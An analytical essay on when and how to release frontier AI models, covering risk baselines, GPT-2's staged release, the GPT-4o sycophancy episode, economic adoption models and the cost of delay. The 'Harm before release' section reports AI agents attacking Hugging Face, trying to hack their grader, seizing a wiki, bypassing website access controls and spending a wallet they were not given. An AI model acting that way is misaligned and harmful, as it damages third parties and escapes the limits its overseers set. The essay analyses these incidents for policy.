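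*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to risk relative to competitors' models in their safety frameworks. A company might weaken its own safeguards if a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones, on the grounds that strict safeguards achieve little when people can use the rival's model instead. Two months later, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked down Google DeepMind's latest framework partly because it allows such comparisons to justify releasing a model.

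This reasoning holds only if the rival's model is a real substitute. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may not know about the riskier model, may find it hard to switch, or may do more damage with two models than with one. The reasoning also doesn't work for accidents. If two companies' models give dangerous health advice, they will reach more people than one would, so the second company's contribution is not small. Companies also struggle to judge how capable a rival's model is and how well its safeguards work. Williams and colleagues suggest that no airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

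To limit the problem, OpenAI's framework allows weaker safeguards only if the company can confirm what the rival has done, announces the change, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully increase, and remains more protective than the rival. These conditions keep OpenAI from becoming the least protective company. But a careless competitor could still lower the standard for everyone, and several increases in risk, each too small to count as meaningful, could add up to a meaningful one.

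None of this shows that risk has already accumulated in this way. It would be hard to tell, because companies measure from different starting points. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines could let total risk rise undetected.

### Fixed baselines and absolute limits

One remedy is to measure every model from the same starting point. In the example of 9 percent steps, suppose the limit is instead a 50 percent increase over the original risk. Four releases would raise the risk to 41 percent above the original, and a fifth would raise it to 54 percent. The company would then have to stop or add safeguards, even though the fifth step was also 9 percent.

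*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this choice as whether to compare a model with a world that has only 2023-level technology or with the riskiest models already available. It recommends that companies state which comparison they use. For open-weight models, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects judging each release against the previous one, calling it a "slippery slope".

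Percentages can mislead even with a fixed baseline. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. A limit should therefore be stated as an amount of harm, such as expected deaths per year. That requires estimating the total risk, which is harder than comparing two models.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, argued in 2025 that a fixed standard could hold back a careful company while others proceeded with weaker safeguards. Its members have an obvious interest in avoiding such a limit, but the Forum also makes the fair point that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. The more time passes after 2023, the harder it becomes to estimate how dangerous the world would be without newer models.

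Anthropic's policy shows how hard it is for one company to keep an absolute limit. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The third version, introduced in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development, and the world might end up less safe. It admitted that this had not yet happened.

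The company kept some safeguards against risk building up gradually. It still reports the absolute risk that remains after its protections, and it promises to acknowledge a significant risk even if its own contribution is small. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the risk report. Its threshold for help with new biological or chemical weapons still uses a world with only the best models of 2023 as its example of the baseline. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research center GovAI, describes the risk reports as covering both overall and marginal risk.

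Measuring against a fixed baseline shows how risk accumulates but doesn't stop it. A company can limit the risk it adds, but limiting the total requires a rule that also binds its competitors. The alternative in *marginal risk is bs*, a cap on how fast marginal risk may rise, would need such a rule too, and someone would have to divide the allowance among the companies. A cap on the rate alone would also only slow the increase, not end it.

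A fixed baseline is also a poor way to decide which models should wait longest. The best models of 2025 and 2026 can both do far more than anything available in 2023, so both would count as highly novel against a 2023 baseline. Comparing them with what people can get today shows which one would give an attacker something new. A graduated rule needs both baselines, because a comparison with current models shows whether holding one model back would achieve much, while a fixed baseline shows whether the risk from all models together has become too high.

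### When a small advance matters

Stein-Perlman thinks small advances need little staging until models come near dangerous abilities. That view is hard to reconcile with a rule based only on the size of each step, because the danger also depends on where the step begins. Suppose an attack has ten stages, and a model's help must be right at every one. If a new model raises the success rate at each stage from 50 to 60 percent, the chance of completing the attack rises from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. If it raises the rate from 80 to 90 percent, the chance rises from 11 to 35 percent, an increase nearly fifty times as large for the same gain at each stage.

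This supports light precautions for most new models, as long as somebody can tell when a model is close to being dangerous, which is when testing is hardest. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections before it had established whether the model needed them. Williams and colleagues quote its explanation that models approaching a threshold take longer to assess. Stein-Perlman thought staged release would be superfluous for a company that tested thoroughly and monitored misuse well, but did not believe any company yet did all of this very well.

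At the time, Stein-Perlman saw no warning signs that models had reached the dangerous region. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos in April 2026 suggests that they have now reached it for attacks on software. A model slightly better than its predecessor at breaking into computers may therefore need a longer wait before release than one that is far better at translating poetry.

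## What does releasing a model teach?

Holding a model back gives its developer more time for testing, but it also delays the public use that reveals what the tests missed. OpenAI's approach is iterative deployment, in which it releases increasingly capable models step by step, watches how people use them, and applies the lessons to the next release. If developers learn much more from use than from testing, a company that waits a year to release its model may know less about it by then than one that began a small release after a month.

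### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI told the NTIA in 2024 that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because it could not predict all the good uses people would find for a model or all the ways they would abuse it. It described working with Microsoft to study and then stop government-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks.

OpenAI learned about this misuse by letting some of it happen. That is a reasonable way to learn if the early damage is small and the company can withdraw the model, but a terrible one if the first serious misuse could kill many people.

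Supporters also argue that society adapts better to several small changes than to one large one. If a company improves a model in private for two years and then releases it, schools, courts and security teams have to adjust to two years of progress at once.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped start the testing group ARC Evals, made a related argument about investment in agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in steps. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) argued that if few people work on agents now, easy improvements will accumulate, and once investors notice, a little money can produce a sudden jump in what agents can do. He called this stock of easy improvements an "overhang" and suggested that using it up early would slow progress later.

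Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would gain back about half a day later on, and considered anything from zero to 0.9 of a day reasonable. A day gained once AI systems are very powerful would probably be worth about twice as much as a day in 2023. On those guesses, the half day gained is worth as much as the full day lost. A return of 0.9 of a day would clearly favor early progress, while a return of zero would clearly favor holding back, so Christiano was ambivalent about the trade.

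The argument is about investment and information, so it applies to release only indirectly. Releasing a model attracts money and shows the public what AI can do, but a company can also publish test results for a model it is withholding. Christiano's "wild guess" was that sharing information about capabilities helps people prepare but also speeds up progress, and that the good from the first is five to ten times the harm from the second. That is a strong reason for companies to be open about the models they withhold, but a weaker reason to release them.

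### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could write coherent paragraphs, and the company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media, so it first published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. The 355-million version followed in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI planned to use findings from the smaller versions to decide what to do with the larger ones.

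During those nine months, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no evidence that anyone had done so. These discussions had declined by mid-May, and the participants showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the initial interest to press coverage. They warned that state-backed groups and sophisticated criminals would be much harder to observe, so their evidence mainly concerned less skilled attackers.

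Four outside research groups studied the model too, some with access to versions OpenAI had not yet published. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale. OpenAI reported average scores of 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The score rose by 0.65 points with the first doubling in size but by only 0.19 with the second, which made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model.

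Other results were less comforting. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognized about 95 percent of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate.

Much of this knowledge did not depend on public release, because it came from OpenAI's own staff and from outside partners, who could have tested all four versions even if OpenAI had published none of them. The public releases mainly added examples of harmless use, such as code-completion tools, and several months without visible misuse. OpenAI also had less control over the timing than one might assume from its schedule, since by August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

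There was no sign in the months after the final release that OpenAI had moved too fast. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported that after an initial burst of discussion there was less experimentation by would-be abusers and no successful misuse. It added that significant improvements in reliability could change this.

In 2019, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google, went to a dinner where OpenAI discussed GPT-2 with other researchers, intending to argue that the company's caution was unreasonable. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) still calls the worries about GPT-2 "completely unfounded" but admits having been "right for the wrong reasons". GPT-2 did no damage because it was not capable enough to do any. Carlini thinks the people who expected later models of this kind to become dangerous were right to worry.

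Jack Clark, who worked on the release at OpenAI and later joined Anthropic, made a similar point in an essay quoted by Willison (2024). He compared forecasting AI risks to trading shares, where someone can correctly predict what will happen and still probably get the timing wrong. By the time he wrote the essay, anyone could train a model like GPT-2 from scratch for about $20.

OpenAI also meant the rollout as practice. Clark told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had staged the release of its own language model, praised the gradual process but questioned the fanfare. A company that raises the alarm over a harmless model may find it harder to persuade people the next time. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recalls that the industry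 rolled its eyes at GPT-2, whereas Anthropic could point to thousands of software flaws when it restricted Mythos.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o is better evidence that testing can miss problems. The company rolled out an update to the model in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

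OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's flattery to several changes that had each looked beneficial. Training adjusts a model to produce answers that earn higher ratings, and one of the changes added a rating based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main rating's influence, which had been limiting the flattery.

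Before launch, the automated tests generally looked good, but none of those required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions, and the small number of users who got the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

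Two days of wider use made the problem clear. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because it runs ChatGPT on its own servers.

Public use settled a question that the tests had left open, but a larger A/B test would probably not have helped. The test measured whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery. Testing ten times as many users would have measured their approval more precisely without showing whether the model was flattering them. A few experts inside OpenAI had noticed something odd, but the company overruled them, so part of the failure was not acting on what it already knew.

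OpenAI learned from people's use of ChatGPT what no laboratory test could have shown, that many had started asking it for deeply personal advice. This had been less common a year earlier and had not been a main focus of the company's safety work. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT every week at the time, so even a subtle change in its manner could affect many of them.

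A rule based on size or novelty would have let this update through with little scrutiny. OpenAI had expected it to be so minor that it did not announce it in advance, and the underlying model had been public for almost a year. The company concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch. That goes too far if it means months of testing for every update, but a model with hundreds of millions of users needs some check on its behavior, however familiar it is.

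### Economic models of learning by adoption

Economists also study whether to wait or to learn by doing. Acemoglu and Lensman (*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, 2024) imagine an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. The damage would be proportional to how capable the technology had become, and some of the sectors that had switched could not switch back.

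Society starts with a probability μ₀ that there will be a disaster. If there is going to be one, it arrives at a constant rate λ, so every quiet year is mildly good news. After *t* years without a disaster, the probability has fallen to

μ(*t*) = μ₀*e*^(−λ*t*) / (μ₀*e*^(−λ*t*) + 1 − μ₀)

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, μ₀ is 20 percent and a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, so λ is 0.05. The probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3 percent after 40. A sector should switch once its gain from the new technology exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. The sectors with the least to lose switch first, and adoption speeds up later as confidence grows.

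Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent. The faster-improving technology spreads more slowly because its potential damage also grows faster, and a short delay matters little compared with the large benefits still to come. This result supports more caution with more capable models only if the damage from a disaster is large and grows with capability. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement speeds up adoption.

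The most important assumption here is that society learns at the same rate regardless of how many people use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by saying that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. They leave for future work the possibility that society learns from early use.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls their assumption "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing. In Gans's two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals the share of possible uses that people have adopted.

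Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, with a 20 percent chance that AI is harmful and also does damage of 5.5 in each period. On average it loses 0.1 per period (1 − 0.2 × 5.5), so nobody should adopt it if there is no way to learn whether it is harmful. With learning by doing, full adoption still loses an average of 0.1 in the first period, but by the second everyone knows whether AI is harmful. If they can give it up, they do so in the bad case and keep the benefit of 1 in the good case, which has an 80 percent chance. The average total is −0.1 + 0.8, or 0.7. If they can't give it up, they lose an average of 0.1 in both periods, despite what they have learned.

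The table adds two policies to this example: adopting AI halfway and then deciding, and waiting for a laboratory test that catches half of all harmful technologies. The figures are invented, and a benefit counts equally in both periods.

| Policy | Total if adoption is reversible | Total if it is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt fully at once | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Adopt by half, then decide | 0.3 | 0.075 |
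| Wait for the laboratory test | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 |

In this example, when people can undo adoption, using the technology at once is best unless the laboratory test would catch at least about 89 percent of harmful technologies. When they can't undo it, even a test that misses half the harmful ones is better than learning by doing. Gans finds more generally that learning by doing favors faster adoption when adoption is reversible. When it is irreversible, the prospect of learning makes an optimist more careful but may persuade a pessimist to try the technology on a limited scale.

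So the two models differ less in their assumptions about AI than in their assumptions about how people find out that something is harmful. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work for many physical products, but doubts that they can predict how people's behavior will change. For example, chatbots may discourage students at first by making them harder to assess, but give them better personal teaching over the years. A short test might detect only the early harm and so delay something useful.

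GPT-4o fits Gans's account fairly well, because OpenAI learned how people were using it by watching them. Laboratory tests are a better way to learn how well a model can break into computers, because testers can measure that skill directly and shouldn't have to wait for criminals to use it.

Reversibility is also harder to judge than it appears in the table. A developer can withdraw a hosted model within a day, but Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to stop using chatbots even after learning that they harm students. Neither theoretical model describes one company deciding when to release one product while its rivals face the same decision.

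### How wide a release has to be

In Gans's model, a release to half of all users gives half the chance of a warning. A much smaller release can have a better chance if the failure is common. By the rule of three, a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses has a 95 percent chance of turning up within about 30,000 uses. A preview with 1,000 people who each make 100 requests a day would reach that number on its first day. The same preview would need about 300 days to have the same chance of revealing a failure that happens once in 10 million uses, whereas a service with hundreds of millions of users would probably encounter it within a day.

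In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a policy in which the regulator decides whether a developer may release a system immediately or must first test it in a limited trial. The regulator then uses the trial's results to choose between full release and withdrawal. Under this policy, the public bears little of the risk while the regulator is still learning. It works best for harms that show up quickly and in a small group.

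The choice of participants matters as much as their number. A limited preview for trusted security firms can show whether a model finds real flaws and how often it raises false alarms. It is unlikely to show how criminals would use the model or how the model affects a lonely teenager who talks to it every night. Companies choose preview users because they are unlikely to cause harm, so the preview is a poor test of misuse. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned an additional trial phase that users could volunteer for, which would include ordinary people but not a representative group.

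Outside evaluators can learn different things. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every frontier company give a team of them lasting access similar to an employee's, and he committed Anthropic to doing this whatever its competitors did. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and study both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. GPT-2's research partners worked only with the model and its output, whereas an evaluator inside a company could notice that a training method rewards cheating. But a small team can't reproduce what millions of users do, so evaluators are a better substitute for public use when the concern is the model's own behavior than when it is society's response.

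Releasing smaller models is the easiest way to learn about release, but also the least reliable. GPT-2's versions were similar enough that experience with one helped predict the next, at least on how credible its text was. That experience was less useful for GPT-3, which was so much more capable that OpenAI chose hosted access over publishing the weights, partly because it could not predict how people would use the model. GPT-3's arithmetic also improved suddenly between two sizes, so a smaller version of the same model can be a poor guide to a larger one. Releasing a small model can still improve the release process, for example by giving a company a working agreement for sharing models with researchers. But companies most need evidence about much stronger models, and a weak model's clean record is poor evidence about those.

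### Harm before release

Events in 2026 showed that it is no longer safe to assume that a model can do little harm until outsiders get it, which the argument so far depends on. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei, nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, which had nothing to do with their task, and the agents also tried to break into the program grading their work.

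Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board earlier in the year, before the very similar events of July. OpenAI did not disclose the takeover for weeks.

The company has since become more open. In September it published six reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October the total had reached 19 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one case, an internal model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning repeatedly included the question of whether this was ethical. In another, a model under test paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet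 that its testers had not given it, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned".

Testing and training can even encourage this behavior. If a grader doesn't detect that a model has cheated, it rewards the result, and training makes the model more likely to cheat the same way again. In the hospital case, the automated grader marked some of the model's answers correct despite how it had obtained the data. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argues that such graders may also have caused the Hugging Face attack.

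Amodei acknowledges that incidents similar to OpenAI's, but less severe, happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The known damage has been small, and the count of 19 incidents is little guide to how often they occur, because we don't know how many times OpenAI ran its agents. Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. This is a forecast, and he is campaigning for slower progress, but the incidents are on record.

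A rule that applies only from the day of release would not have prevented any of these incidents. A longer wait could make the problem worse if the company spends the extra months running the model on tasks connected to the live internet. After the incidents, OpenAI cut off live internet access during training and evaluation, improved its graders and extended its monitoring to all such runs. It learned these lessons without selling access to the models involved, but the owners of the affected websites had not agreed to be part of its training and evaluation runs.

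### What extra time is good for

Amodei argues that extra time has become much more valuable since 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the strongest models. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to prevent deception and similar failures would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show these failures, and Amodei calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight". If researchers had an extra year or two to spend on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the danger.

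This agrees with Christiano, who expected in 2023 that a day of research would be worth more once the systems under study resembled the ones people were worried about. On that view, time gained by slowing down now is more useful for research than time gained by a long pause in 2023 would have been.

Amodei is asking for slower progress in capabilities, which is different from delaying the release of a finished model. If a company withholds a model but uses it to train a stronger one at full speed, its researchers gain little time before they have to turn to the next model. Releasing the model would also let more outsiders study it. Withholding it makes sense for research only if the people who already have access can do most of the useful work, or if wider access would be too dangerous.

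The time also has to be used for research and monitoring. In June 2026, OpenAI had models worth studying and records of what those models had done, yet it did not learn of three of that month's incidents until August or September.

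## What does delaying a release cost, and who pays?

The longer a company takes to prepare a model for release, the longer most people go without it. A delay also affects outside researchers, who can't study the model, and the developer, which loses revenue and ground to rivals. The public may also lose if a few companies can do things that nobody else can. These losses tend to grow as models improve, so greater capability does not automatically justify a longer delay.

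### What users lose

The best way to find out what people gain from generative AI is to ask how much money they would want for giving it up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, put this question to about 1,900 American users in March 2026. Each person saw one amount, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500, and said whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return. If *A*(*p*) is the share of users who would accept *p* dollars, the average value of a month's access is

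∫₀⁵⁰⁰ (1 − *A*(*p*)) d*p*

Adding up the share of users who would refuse each successive dollar amount gives an average of $124.50 a month, up from $98 in July 2025. Multiplied by 115 million users and 12 months, that comes to $172 billion a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives $183 billion for July 2026, 58 percent more than a year earlier.

The median was only about $11 a month, so a minority of users account for most of the total. The offers were hypothetical, which can distort answers. The calculation leaves out any value above $500, though 12 percent of people refused even that much, and it leaves out what employers gain. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Alex Imas saw signs of such gains in aggregate statistics by March 2026.

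The survey's main limitation for estimating the cost of delay is that it compares having all chatbots with having none. People waiting for a new model still have the old ones, so they lose only the improvement. The average value rose by $26.50 between the first two surveys, which were eight months apart. Even if better models caused the whole increase, withholding eight months of progress by every company would cost American users about $3 billion a month, compared with $14 billion for taking all chatbots away.

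Users would lose less if one company delayed a release than if every company did, because they could switch to a rival's model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The average value fell slightly between March and July 2026, although companies kept releasing new models. But a survey of users can't measure what a model is worth to people who never use it, such as patients who benefit from a drug it helped discover.

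### What researchers, developers and the public lose

Delaying a release keeps outside researchers from finding faults that the company's staff missed. EleutherAI gave this as a reason for publishing its counterpart to GPT-3. This harm is the easiest to reduce, since a company can give researchers early access, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. But the company then decides who examines its model, and it may leave out its harshest critics.

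Developers lose sales from a delay, though their sales are small compared with what users gain from AI. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson that Americans gained $97 billion from generative AI in 2024, while OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned about $7 billion from it in the US.

Falling behind rivals may worry a developer more than a few months' lost sales. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic said it had postponed a training run to better protect its weights and warned investors that safety measures could slow it down against competitors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow development on its own and expects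 to lose to rivals unless it automates its own research. Zhou's *The China Clause* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that tighter Western rules could help competitors in less regulated regions.

A company selling shares has good legal reasons to list everything that might go wrong, so these warnings don't show how large the losses would be. Its behavior is better evidence of the pressure. In September 2026, Anthropic was considering a new release to counter OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), although its chief executive had just called for an industry-wide slowdown.

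Limits on access also have drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic began relaxing some safeguards on its Mythos and Fable models after customers complained about how often the models refused requests. Unpredictable restrictions can do further damage. After the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, the company told investors that similar actions could cause "significant reputational harm" (Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). In medicine, Gans cites a finding that patenting of implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability law.

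The public's loss is the hardest to estimate. People who defend hospitals or power grids have to wait too, unless the company gives them early access. Meanwhile, as the AI Futures Project warned, insiders who keep using the model pull further ahead of everyone else, especially if it helps them build the next one. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a scenario in which AI that outperforms top experts does research ten times as fast as AI that has only just automated software engineering, with the same computing power.

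### Why harm has to rise faster than benefit

A more capable model can do more harm, but it can also do more good, so delaying it by a month forgoes more benefit. Suppose a small model yields 1 unit of benefit a month and could do 10 units of harm, while a frontier model yields 20 units of benefit a month and could do 5,000 units of harm. Suppose also that a month's delay cuts the chance of the harm by one percentage point for each model. The last row of the table shows what happens if the frontier model could do only 200 units of harm.

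| Model | Possible harm | Harm avoided by a month's delay | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Frontier | 5,000 | 50 | 20 |
| Frontier, less dangerous | 200 | 2 | 20 |

Delay is clearly worthwhile for the dangerous frontier model. For the less dangerous one, the benefits lost to delay are ten times the harm prevented, the same ratio as for the small model. This frontier model could do 20 times as much harm as the small model, but it also does 20 times as much good, so there is no more reason to delay it than the small one.

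When each month of delay cuts the risk by one percentage point, delay is worthwhile only if the possible harm is more than 100 times the monthly benefit. The harm also has to be preventable. If the first month of testing cut the dangerous model's risk by only 0.3 points, perhaps because nobody knew what to test for, the delay would avoid 15 units of expected harm but lose 20 units of benefit.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports this. In the model, damage grows with capability, but a bigger lead over the old technology still makes adoption more attractive, other things being equal. They recommend slower adoption because of faster improvement, not because of the size of the lead.

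A company may make the wrong decision about delay even if it knows all the numbers. Suppose it earns 2 of the dangerous model's 20 units of monthly benefit and would bear only 1 of the 50 units of harm that a month's delay avoids. The company would lose 2 units by waiting and avoid losing 1, so it would release the model at once, although waiting would leave society 30 units better off. With different shares, a company afraid of lawsuits could wait too long, because it would ignore most of the benefit its users were missing.

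### How long waiting keeps paying

A tenth month of delay may not be worthwhile even if the first month is. Suppose, as in the earlier example of three models, that each month of work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. If the dangerous model starts with a 10 percent chance of doing its 5,000 units of harm, the company should release it after nine months, because a tenth month would prevent about 19 units of expected harm and cost 20.

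By then the delay has gained 126 units overall. Waiting 18 months would still leave the company 65 units better off than releasing the model immediately, but the second nine months would have lost 61 units. So showing that a long delay is better than none doesn't show that all of it was worthwhile.

Faster safety work can justify a shorter delay. If each month of work removed half of the remaining risk, a four-month delay would be enough. If progress is very slow, any delay may be unjustified, since removing 3 percent of the risk in the first month would save only 15 units.

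Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds the same pattern when the cost of delay is counted in lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and AI far beyond human abilities might cure most diseases and aging. Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would raise people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, while a failure would kill everyone. If the chance of failure is *x*, an immediate launch is better for the average person than none at all when

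(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. When waiting can reduce the risk, Bostrom often favors developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects to Bostrom's focus on people alive today. Killing everyone would also prevent all later generations from existing, and if those lives count, a much smaller risk could justify a long delay. Bostrom deliberately leaves that question for later work. The 97 percent figure also depends on people gaining 1,400 years of life, and releasing a chatbot wouldn't give them that. Bostrom's result on timing applies more widely because it depends on what each extra month of delay achieves.

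The results of Gan's model depend heavily on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. In one scenario, researchers have 30 months to cut the monthly risk of catastrophe to about 1/57 of its unprotected level. If a company put all its computing into safety, this would take about 17 months at the assumed productivity. At half that productivity, it would take more than 34 months, so no schedule could meet the deadline. One cautious policy in the model reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value in the first two. These numbers depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and they describe slower development, which costs more than holding back a finished model.

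### The "drug lag"

Drug regulators have dealt with a similar trade-off for decades. In 1962, the US began requiring companies to prove that a new drug worked before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would approve it. By the late 1960s, new drugs were reaching patients in other countries months or years before Americans could get them, a delay critics called the "drug lag".

A drug regulator can err by approving a bad drug or by withholding a good one. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, written by critics of the agency, argues that people who attack the FDA for moving too fast count only the bad approvals. It suggests that faster approval might be worthwhile even if it caused hundreds of extra deaths, provided it saved thousands of lives. Victims of a bad drug can sue and appear in the news, but a patient who dies waiting may never know which drug would have helped. The losses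 from withholding an AI model are similarly hidden, because nobody sees what people would have done with it.

Delaying some drugs clearly does great harm. Philipson, Sun and colleagues studied drugs for HIV, breast cancer and non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. Introducing them a year earlier would have been worth far more to patients than the research costs it would have saved, which were at most $33 million. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2022) concludes that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". Mulligan adds that people waiting for a treatment to be approved often turn to unsafe ones that the FDA doesn't control. Similarly, someone who can't get a well-guarded AI model might use an open one whose safeguards have been removed.

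Quick approval has also done harm. Merck sold its arthritis drug Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* proposes comparing such harms with the benefits of faster approval, using data on when drugs were approved and withdrawn and how well they sold. A similar calculation for AI would be difficult because developers have withdrawn few models over safety and can't withdraw open weights.

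The FDA responded to the drug lag by reviewing the most valuable drugs faster. It aims to review a standard drug in about 10 months and a major advance in 6, with the same standard of proof for both. Making the most capable AI models wait longest would do the opposite. In the example above, finishing a review four months sooner would be worth 80 units for a frontier model and 4 for a small one. A frontier model may need much more testing, but that is a reason to hire more testers before resorting to a longer wait.

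### Harm to people who never chose the risk

The comparison with drugs fails because AI models can hurt people who don't use them. A drug's side effects fall mostly on the people who take it, and a cancer patient may reasonably accept a 5 percent chance of dying from a treatment if the disease is more dangerous. But the user of an AI model can't accept a risk on behalf of a hospital that someone else uses the model to attack. Antibiotics are a partial exception among drugs, since overuse breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people.

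Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) draw a different lesson from drug regulation than the FDA's critics do. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, they argue that because AI's most serious risks fall on everyone, companies should not be the only ones to decide what is safe enough, and some models should not be released at all. That is a good argument for independent review, but it does not show how long a review should take.

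Compensation may not solve the problem either. Anthropic says in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If so, victims would bear much of the loss themselves.

The two errors may also differ far more in size for AI models than for drugs. The FDA's critics could weigh hundreds of deaths against thousands of lives saved. In the example above, a frontier model that provides 20 units of benefit a month would take almost 21 years to make up for 5,000 units of harm.

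## How soon do rivals match a model that is held back?

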